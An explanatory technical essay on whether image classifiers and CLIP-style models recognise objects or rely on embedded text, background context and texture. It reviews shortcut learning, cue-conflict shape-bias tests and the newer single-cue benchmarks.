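# Whether vision models recognise objects or the text and context that accompany a label, and how to test it

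## What it means for a model to recognise an object

In image classification, a program takes in a grid of pixels and must choose the right name for the picture from a list of candidates, such as "apple" or "guitar". *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) defines human object recognition as the ability to identify an object or category from the combination of visual features observed. A program can choose the right name without this ability, because the photograph may contain other clues, such as an orchard around the apple or the word "apples" printed on a crate beside it.

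A cue is any property of the image that helps predict the label, such as the apple's outline, the texture of its skin, the word on the crate or the trees. The printed word is embedded text, which, unlike a caption, is part of the picture. The trees, grass and crate are context, which is everything in the image except the labelled object and written text. A model may use any of these cues, or a mixture of them, and its output will be "apple" in each case. Training doesn't determine which cues the model uses, because of what the two common training methods reward.

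### From picture to label

A supervised classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. ImageNet, the standard collection, supplies 1.28 million of them in 1,000 classes. The network's encoder turns a picture $x$ into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into one score $h_k(x)$ for each class $k$. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}$$

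Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln P(k\mid x)$ for the correct class, averaged over the pictures. This loss is smallest when the score for each class is, up to a constant, the logarithm of its true probability given the picture, a known result that Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) restate in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

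Contrastive vision-language models learn to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones, instead of using a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a vector $u$ and another turns the text into a vector $v$. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1, when they point the same way.

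Training proceeds in batches of $N=32{,}768$ pairs. A batch allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text, of which $N$ are real. Write $s_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j/\tau$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, where the temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

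The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the matching text for image $i$ from all $N$ texts, and the right-hand term does the same for picking the image that matches text $i$, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". A model that scores all pairings alike has a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4. The loss falls towards zero as the real pairs score further above the others.

A trained CLIP becomes a classifier by substitution. Someone who wants to sort pictures into $K$ classes writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and passes the sentences through the text encoder to get $v_1,\dots,v_K$. The answer for a picture with vector $u$ is

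$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_{k}\;u\cdot v_k$$

which is the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the image's. Nobody trains the model on that particular set of classes, so the procedure goes by the name of zero-shot classification. The wording matters somewhat: Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% on ImageNet from the template over the bare class name, and another 3.5% from averaging the vectors of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, level with the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, and it got there without any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

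### What the objectives leave open

Both losses treat the image $x$ as a whole. The supervised loss relates it to a class and CLIP's relates it to a text, but neither has a term that refers to a region of the image or separates the apple's pixels from the crate's. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) likewise notes that CLIP's only supervision is which image goes with which text. This is not true of every model descended from CLIP. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), later models changed the scale, the loss or the set of training tasks, and some added dense predictions, which cover the image piece by piece.

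The best attainable scores show what follows. In the limit of very large batches, as Uesaka and colleagues explain, CLIP's loss reaches its minimum when the similarity of image $x$ and text $y$ equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

$$\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This is the logarithm of the factor by which the picture raises the probability of the text. As a made-up example, if one text in a million reads "ripe apples", and the probability rises to one in a thousand given a certain photograph, the optimal score is $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. The score is the same whether the fruit, the lettering on the crate or the orchard raised the probability. The supervised optimum also doesn't depend on which of these was responsible. Real training doesn't reach these optima, partly because a dot product of two vectors cannot express every pattern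 of similarity, so the formulas describe what the losses reward, not necessarily what a given model has learned.

Text can specify a concept, but it doesn't show which part of an image the concept refers to. Radford and colleagues point out that one image often contains many concepts, so a learner with only example pictures has to guess which of them the label means. The learner may assume it means the main object, but they note that there is "no guarantee". They argue that text can remove this ambiguity by specifying the concept directly. However, a model trained on captions can still link the text to the wrong part of the image. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of a landbird photographed against land, with the caption "a photo of a landbird". The caption mentions only the bird, but if most pictures with such captions also show land, the model can associate the land with the caption and later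 infer the caption from the land.

A contrastive loss can reach its minimum in a model that discards a feature. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved this for a setting with images only, where each matching pair is two altered copies of one picture. Assuming that features vary independently and uniformly, they showed that for any feature, one encoder that keeps it and another that discards it can both reach the lowest possible loss. They then trained seven small networks on photographs of objects with handwritten digits pasted on top. Across the seven, a lower loss went with fewer errors about the digit and more errors about the object. Seven is a small sample, but 33 other networks trained on coloured and textured shapes followed a similar pattern, representing colour better and shape and texture worse as the loss fell.

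Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tried something close to this on CLIP. They gave each image in two captioned collections its own number, unrelated to the scene, then laid it over the picture as handwritten digits and added it to the end of each caption. After further training on these pairs, CLIP matched images to captions perfectly as long as the numbers were there. Without them, it did worse than before the extra training. CLIP lost nothing when the numbers were only on the images or only in the captions, so the harm came from the easy link they made between image and caption. The experiment shows that the training loss lets CLIP rely on such links. It doesn't measure how much CLIP's original training relied on them, because each number identified its pair without fail, which writing in ordinary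 photographs rarely does.

Radiology offers an example without artificial digits. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many reports in a batch may be true of the same scan, since "no pleural effusion" fits every patient without fluid around the lungs. If $m$ texts fit a scan and the model scores them all equally, the probability of the paired text is at most $1/m$ and the loss cannot go below $\ln m$. To reduce the loss further, the model has to distinguish the scan by something other than the findings, such as a border marker, a medical device or text in the image. On chest X-rays, the model's accuracy at pointing to an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 at its best checkpoint to 0.213 at the end of training, while the loss kept falling. Gao and colleagues argue that this pressure to use other cues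 nearly vanishes on web data, where a caption seldom fits another picture in the batch. However, a printed word that also occurs in the caption is still useful evidence there.

### A definition with two conditions

Since the training objectives do not separate the object from its surroundings, the definition of recognition has to. A model recognises an object if its answers meet two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The answer stays the same when the embedded text and the context change and the object does not.
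- **Sensitivity.** The answer changes when an object of another class takes the first one's place and the text and context stay as they were.

Let $f(o,w,b)$ be the answer to a picture with object $o$, word $w$ and background $b$. Invariance requires $f(o,w,b)=f(o,w',b')$ for any other word $w'$ and background $b'$. Sensitivity requires $f(o,w,b)\neq f(o',w,b)$ whenever $o$ and $o'$ belong to different classes. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that answers "apple" to everything is invariant, and one that gives every combination of object, word and background its own answer is sensitive. A model needs both properties and must also name each object correctly. A program that returns whatever word the picture contains has neither property, because its answer depends only on the word.

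Neuroscientists set a similar pair of conditions. Core object recognition needs both invariance and selectivity, according to *Biological direct-shortcut deep residual learning for sparse visual processing*. Their invariance mostly concerns the object's own appearance, which varies with viewing angle, distance and light, while the condition here concerns the object's surroundings and the writing on it. This condition also deliberately leaves open whether the model relies on shape or texture. Texture belongs to the object as much as shape does, so a model that recognises apples by the texture of their skin alone could satisfy both conditions.

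In practice, each condition holds to a degree, and the natural measure is the share of pictures in which the answer stays the same or changes as it should. For the test to be fair, a new word must not cover the apple, and a replacement object should be about as large and as visible as the original.

### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Test accuracy is the share of new pictures that a model names correctly. It measures neither condition, because nobody changes anything in those pictures. Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so the same cues appear together in the test as in training. If 95% of the cows in a collection of cow and camel pictures stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, a program that uses only the ground to name the animal scores 95%.

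*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its smallest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network learned to sort them and did equally well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network dropped to random guessing because it had learned to sort by location. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller), and no test that keeps the original arrangement can tell them apart.

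The same thing happens outside toy examples. One system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues also retell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls until somebody controlled for the smell of the paint. They caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability before checking whether a shortcut would explain the result.

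Accuracy is not a reliable measure of whether CLIP recognises objects, because CLIP can label an image correctly from the background or incorrectly while attending to the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a method that groups patches of an image into regions, hides each region in turn and records how the prediction changes. CLIP labels a water ouzel correctly, but its answer depends on the surrounding water. It labels a jaguar as a cheetah even though its attention is on the animal.

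Failures of sensitivity are just as easy to miss. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks whose answers hardly change in response to most of the features people would use to classify an image, a fault called excessive invariance. They also mention that a network might label an empty, lush hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". An ordinary test set contains few empty hillsides, so this mistake barely lowers accuracy.

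Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that more data would stop models from relying on shortcuts, since natural relationships such as cows on grass persist at any scale. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) supports this with an audit of 194 models. It measures worst-group performance, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of pictures where it does worst, rather than average accuracy, which a shortcut can inflate.

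### When text and context are fair evidence

Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". The two conditions can look too strict, because written labels are often accurate. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) observe in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that text on products, signs and labels frequently appears next to the thing it names. For example, a person can reasonably conclude from the word "peas" on a tin that it holds peas.

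If an image shows a book with the title *Apples* on its cover, and the candidate labels are "book", "lamp" and "apple", the right answer is "book", and a model should still give that answer if the title changes. A model that answers "apple" has named the book's subject. If the task is instead to identify which book it is, the title is part of what makes it that book, so changing the title changes the object. The definition works for both tasks if the experimenter first fixes the list of labels and then decides what belongs to the object under that list.

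Whether a brand logo is part of what a model should recognise also depends on the labels. If the labels are "van" and "bus", a delivery firm's logo on the side is incidental, and a model that relies on it to recognise vans will fail on a bus with the same logo. If the labels are delivery firms, the logo is what the model should identify. Logos can consist of letters, a drawing or both, so an experimenter who removes text from pictures has to decide beforehand whether to remove logos too.

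The blurred object is a harder case. If a photograph of a kitchen counter contains a grey smudge that, on its own, could equally be a kettle or a motorcycle helmet, "kettle" is the sensible answer. Both training objectives also reward that answer, since the kitchen makes a kettle more likely. People use context too. They react faster to objects in expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though missing context harms their answers much less than it harms a network's. Yet the answer "kettle" fails the invariance condition, because the best answer would change to "helmet" if the same smudge were on a garage shelf.

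The definition should cover only pictures in which the object alone is enough to identify it. With the smudge, the model has made a good inference about what kitchens contain, which is not a failure but is not recognition of the object either. One safeguard is to crop each object out of its surroundings, show it to people, and test models only on the objects that people can still name. Even then, failing the invariance condition is not a problem for every use. A stock-keeping system that reads labels works as long as the boxes are labelled correctly.

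### Preference, reliance and encoded information

Several cues usually support an answer at once, and researchers have studied three things about them: preference, reliance and encoded information. A model's preference is the cue that decides its answer when cues disagree. Its reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses when an experimenter removes that cue and leaves the others intact. Encoded information is what a researcher can read out of the model's internal activations, whether or not the model uses it to answer.

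An invented model can illustrate the differences. It adds up points for each class and returns the class with the most. An object adds 2 points to its own class, a printed word adds 4 to the class it names, and a background adds 1 to the class it usually appears with. The classes are "apple" and "iPod", and the background in the pictures is a fruit bowl.

| Picture | Points for "apple" | Points for "iPod" | Answer |
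|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in a fruit bowl, no word | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | apple |
| Apple, background removed | 2 | 0 | apple |
| Fruit bowl, apple removed | 1 | 0 | apple |
| Apple in a fruit bowl, with the word "iPod" | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | iPod |
| iPod in a fruit bowl, no word | 1 | 2 | iPod |

The model names the plain photograph correctly and still does so when the background is removed, so a removal test shows no reliance on background. It also shows no reliance on the object, because the model still answers "apple" when only the empty fruit bowl is left. Either cue is enough for the right answer, and accuracy falls only when both are gone. Adding the word "iPod", as in a well-known demonstration with a real apple and a paper label, changes the answer to "iPod", because the word's 4 exceeds the 2 + 1 from the object and background. A conflict test therefore shows a strong preference for the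 written word, which a removal test on ordinary apple photographs can't detect because they contain no writing.

Despite the flip, the model can respond to the fruit itself. In the last row of the table, its answer changes when an iPod replaces the apple in the bowl, as the sensitivity condition requires. When "iPod" is printed on both pictures, the model answers "iPod" for both and no longer meets the condition. Whether this model recognises apples therefore depends on whether the pictures contain misleading words, and an experimenter must include such words to discover this.

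A model can also encode which object is present and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that the model stores its evidence about object, word and background in separate activations before adding them up. A researcher could train a linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier, on these activations to classify the object. The probe would identify the apple every time, even in the picture that the model calls an iPod. Materzyńska and colleagues found that in CLIP, a real model, a linear projection of the image vector can largely separate written words from visual content. But finding information inside a model does not establish that the answer depends on it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by ablation, which means switching off a component and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

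Accuracy misses changes in a model's scores that leave the top class the same. For example, removing the fruit bowl shrinks the lead of "apple" over "iPod" from 3 points to 2. CLIP gives a similarity for every class, so an experimenter can record the size of the lead as well as the winner.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove cues or put them in conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, prefer removal. They argue that a model may follow a cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the model depends on something else in ordinary pictures. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, accept the distinction but find a weakness in removal tests. The loss of accuracy depends on how much information the experimenter removed as well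 as on how much the model needed it. In the invented model, halving the 4-point word and deleting the 2-point object both lower accuracy by two points, so someone who did not know the first removal was partial would rate the two cues as equal. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare alterations that reduce the differences between categories by similar amounts, and they reverse the earlier ranking of shape and texture as a result.

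Conflict tests have a similar difficulty. The standard conflict pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) shows examples in which the two cues are poorly separated. Words raise a simpler version of the same problem. If the letters were small and faint, the word might be worth 1 point instead of 4, and the apple would outscore it. A measured preference therefore holds only for one model and one way of presenting the cues. To find the separate weights, an experimenter has to vary object, word and background in every combination.

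## Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test sets an object's shape against its surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) devised it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to settle a disagreement about how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. A CNN passes small filters over the whole picture and combines their responses layer by layer. Many researchers assumed that CNNs recognise an object, such as a car, by its shape, because the layers build edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Other evidence suggested that CNNs rely on texture. They could still classify pictures with the overall shape scrambled, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the outline but lose the surface.

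### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and knife. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were pictures filled with skin or fur, while many of the textures for man-made objects showed the object repeated, such as a crowd of bottles. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study named correctly.

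Their first tests removed cues by turning the objects into black silhouettes or edge drawings. The networks were far less accurate than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge drawings. The networks may have needed texture, but they might also have failed on the drawings because they had been trained only on photographs. The group therefore wanted pictures that kept the statistics of a photograph but contained contradictory cues.

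They made these with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the content of one picture with the style of another. Let $F_{ip}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $p$ in one layer of a trained network. The algorithm summarises a picture's texture in a Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

Each entry in a Gram matrix measures how strongly two filters respond at the same places, summed over the whole image, so it doesn't record where those places are. To make a picture of a cat with elephant skin, for example, the algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its filter responses resemble those of a cat photograph at each position and its Gram matrices resemble those of elephant skin.

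The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs, from which the group made 1,280 pictures, 80 per category. In 80 of the 1,280, the shape and texture come from the same category, and later studies leave these out. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a flash of noise that limited further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures, and the group mapped their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

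If $n_s$ answers name the shape's category and $n_t$ name the texture's, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

The scores exclude answers that name neither category. People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's first answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and its next two were a lemur and a black swan. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

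### Training on repainted photographs

The texture preference could have come from the architecture or from the training pictures. To find out, the group repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. This mostly preserved the object's shape, but its texture no longer helped to predict the label. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one that made the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning that algorithm's quirks.

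A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures scored 81% on the conflict test, up from 22% with the same architecture. A test with BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, confirmed that repainting had removed most of the useful local texture. A BagNet using patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of repainted pictures, even after training on the repainted set.

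Training on repainted pictures also carried over to photographs better than the reverse. The network trained on repainted pictures had the right class in its first five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the standard network, trained on photographs, did so for 16.4% of repainted pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures also withstood most kinds of image distortion better, except blur. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, and its first guess was right for 60.2% of ImageNet photographs, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then again on photographs alone raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network.

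### What moved the score later

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. One of their tests used large letters built from small copies of another letter, a design from 1970s psychology in which both cues are letters and differ only in scale. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. The researchers therefore looked for the cause of texture bias in ImageNet training and traced it mainly to a routine step.

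Programmers usually vary the training pictures by cropping them at random, sometimes down to 8% of the area. A crop that small may contain plenty of a dog's fur and very little of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the other three networks they tried also moved towards shape. Next they put random cropping back and added other alterations one after another, each on top of the last:

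| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
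| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture stayed close to 60% in every row, so the additional shape answers replaced texture answers. The network's accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The last column shows the accompanying drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The effect of architecture is less clear. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use self-attention, which lets each patch draw on all the others from the first layer, whereas a CNN starts from neighbouring pixels. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that transformers have a higher shape bias by default, but Hermann et al. found little difference when self-attention replaced convolution. Training is a likely confounder, because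 developers often train transformers on blended or partly covered images. Kim et al. avoid comparing CNNs with transformers for this reason.

Language supervision also seems to raise shape bias, which reaches about 60% in zero-shot classification for a CLIP model with a large vision transformer. According to earlier work cited by Gavrikov and colleagues, however, CLIP's kind of training increased shape bias in transformers but not in CNNs, so captions alone can't explain the increase. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter form of language supervision that uses no captions. One version of their method rewards a network when the similarities between its image vectors match those between a language model's vectors for the class descriptions. Another passes the image vectors through a frozen piece of a language model. Both versions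 moved answers towards shape on a new set of conflict pictures.

The largest increase in shape bias came from imitating how infants see. Newborns have blurred vision, weak colour perception and little sensitivity to contrast. For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected decades of measurements of how these abilities develop up to age 25 and degraded the training pictures to match. Each pass through the data represented about two months of life. A standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34. The version tuned most strongly for shape reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%).

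Blur mattered less than researchers had assumed. The network had a shape bias of 0.73 with only the development of contrast sensitivity, 0.41 with only the development of sharpness, and 0.85 with all three kinds of development together. Shuffling the stages in time produced a lower shape bias than presenting them chronologically. Lu and colleagues trained each of these variants once, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is large. Their method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including both CNNs and transformers.

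They also ran a test that doesn't use style transfer, in which the parts of a scene form an abstract shape. The network with the simulated childhood identified 36.2% of the shapes, against 8.7% for the standard network. One trained on repainted photographs identified only 14.3%, although such networks do very well on the conflict test. A high shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise a shape formed by separate parts.

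Researchers still use the 2018 pictures. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. In the conflict test, the classifier moved clearly towards the human preference for shape. Kihara and colleagues interpret this result only as a change of preference, but they argue from other tests, including ones with noise and image compression, that the classifier also depends less on fine texture.

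### Changing the answer by changing the question

All the methods so far changed the training, but Gavrikov and colleagues changed only the question they asked the model. They studied models that pass the output of a vision encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that replies in words, so a user can ask for a particular cue.

They measured shape bias in two ways, both using the 2018 formula. For multiple choice, they showed the model a conflict picture, asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories with letters. For captioning, they asked for a short description and used a text encoder to find the category closest in meaning to the reply. Among models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for captioning. Most models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 53% and 74% on multiple choice, well above ResNet-50 and well below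 people.

The vision encoder alone doesn't determine a model's score. Eight of the models used the same CLIP encoder, and their scores ranged from 3.9 points below the encoder's own score to 4.2 points above it. Across all the encoders compared, the differences between model and encoder ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points.

Next, they replaced the neutral question with an instruction to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the picture. Asking for texture usually lowered the shape bias, while asking for shape often changed little. They then had a language model write new prompts and improve them using the measured result of each. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias was 68% with the neutral question, and the prompts found this way lowered it to as little as 49% or raised it to as much as 72%. The share of answers that named either cue hardly changed, so the prompts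 were not simply causing mistakes. Because the search optimised the prompts on the test pictures, the range shows that prompts can steer the bias, but not how well these prompts would work on new pictures.

If wording alone can move the score by 23 points, the encoder must pass on information about both cues, and a later part of the model must determine which one becomes the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the probabilities that three of the models gave to each answer letter, and found that nearly all the probability went to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape's category and the texture's category for only 17.7% of pictures. The cue that didn't determine the answer was therefore usually not the second choice either, although a different prompt could make it the answer.

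For these models, then, a shape bias of 68% depends on both the model and the question it was asked. People are similar in that instructions can shift their default bias but not easily reverse it. In a control experiment from the 2018 study, people whom the researchers told to ignore shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of roughly 70%.

### Problems with the pictures and the score

Kim et al. found three faults with the conflict-picture test. The first is that style transfer doesn't separate the cues cleanly. It defines shape and texture by what a network's filters respond to, which may not match what a person would call shape or texture. If the "shape" part of the conflict pictures carried shape, categories easy to recognise from pure silhouettes and edge drawings should also be easy to recognise from that part. This was true for edges but not for silhouettes. Success with the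 texture part also correlated with success on the pure shape pictures, which it shouldn't if texture carried no shape. One reason may be that a texture made from a crowd of bottles contains the outlines of bottles.

Style transfer also offers no control over how much of each cue appears in the picture. In one example, elephant skin completely hides a keyboard. Kim et al. asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict pictures. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

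The second fault is that the formula ignores how often a model names either the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a model gets worse at texture without getting much better at shape. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, applying an edge filter to half of the training pictures raised shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%, but shape answers rose by only about one percentage point, while texture answers fell by nearly ten.

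The last fault is that the test restricts the list of labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture, but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat", although the network would normally answer "rabbit". With the restricted list, the CNNs that Kim et al. tested named the shape in 20% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 30%. With every label allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%, so about three quarters of the answers named neither. The effect on the shape bias ratio can be much smaller than this suggests. ResNet-50's was just under 20% with all labels and 22% with the restricted list.

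### Separate pictures for each cue

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. It has 6,000 pictures, 300 in each of 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, clock and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, brain coral and cheetah.

To make a shape picture, the program cuts out the object, blurs its interior to suppress surface detail, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it crops patches from inside the object, where there is no outline, and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

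The new score uses the rank of the correct label among all the labels. If the correct label for picture $i$ comes in at rank $r_i$, then over $N$ pictures

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, so a near miss scores higher than a distant one. Kim et al. calculate one score from the shape pictures and another from the texture pictures. They still report a ratio, $S_\text{shape}/(S_\text{shape}+S_\text{texture})$, but alongside the two scores.

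CNNs cope with these pictures far better than with the old ones. Their first guess, with all labels allowed, was right for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, against the 4% and 21% above. The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches is a useful check, since it cannot see an outline as a whole, and it does score close to zero on shape. All the other networks in this selection from Kim et al.'s results are versions of ResNet-50:

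| Network | Shape bias, 2018 pictures | New shape score | New texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Trained on photographs and repainted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then trained again on photographs | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Trained on blended and partly erased pictures | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

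The old and new results often conflict. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny alterations designed to mislead the network. A network trained this way has the highest shape bias in the table on the 2018 pictures, but it is worse than the standard network at recognising shapes on their own. The network trained on blended pictures is the best in the table at recognising shapes, although it looks slightly more texture-biased than the standard one on the 2018 pictures.

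Kim et al. argue that the new benchmark is more trustworthy because it matches their expectations that training methods that discourage the use of texture should raise the preference for shape, and that adversarial training shouldn't affect it. The old benchmark doesn't show this pattern. The argument is partly circular because the expectation about adversarial training is open to dispute, and Kihara and colleagues treat reduced reliance on texture as a known side effect of adversarial training. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim et al. repeated the comparison with less distinctive categories, none of the four methods expected to raise shape preference did so by a statistically significant amount.

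White contours on black are also the kind of picture that Geirhos and colleagues moved away from, since a network may fail on them because its training included few like them. An accuracy of 46% shows that this problem is milder here but doesn't rule it out. Because no picture contains two competing cues, the new ratio compares how well a network does with each cue alone. It cannot show which cue would determine the network's answer if both were present, so it complements a well-made conflict test but doesn't replace one.

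### What remains of the 2018 claim

The difference between people and the CNNs of that time holds up. The human score of 96% may be too high, since people struggled to name the textures even when asked to. But the networks mostly gave the texture's category for the same pictures, so they must have been using the pictures differently from people. There is now stronger evidence that training causes the preference, since cropping, colour changes and a simulated childhood all changed the networks' scores without any change to their architecture.

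The conflict test doesn't establish the broader claim that texture matters more than shape when a CNN recognises an object. The standard ResNet-50's answers favoured texture by about 3.5 to 1 on that test in 2018, but the model does about equally well with either cue alone. Neither result measures how much it relies on each cue; that requires tests that suppress one cue at a time.

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that a higher shape bias improves accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. The network that beat the standard one on ImageNet had been trained on photographs again after the repainted pictures, and its shape bias on the conflict test is 23%, almost the same as the standard network's 22%. Its ability to recognise shapes did improve, from 0.56 to 0.68 on the new score. The conflict test also gives contradictory results about how shape bias relates to accuracy.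 Among networks with the same architecture and different training, those with a stronger texture bias tend to be more accurate, while among different architectures with the same training, those with a stronger shape bias tend to be. Kim et al. scored the two cues separately and found that the more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be better at recognising both shape and texture.

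## Object parts and overall shape

The conflict test treats local and global shape as one cue. Local shape is the shape of individual edges and parts, such as the curve of an elephant's trunk. Global shape is how the parts are arranged, with the trunk at the front of the head, the head at one end of the body and the legs below. A model can use local shape without global shape because each part fits within a small region of the image. If a network adds a point to its "elephant" score wherever it detects a trunk, the score is the same when the trunk grows out of the animal's back. Photographs almost never show that, so ignoring the arrangement hurts the network's training performance very little.

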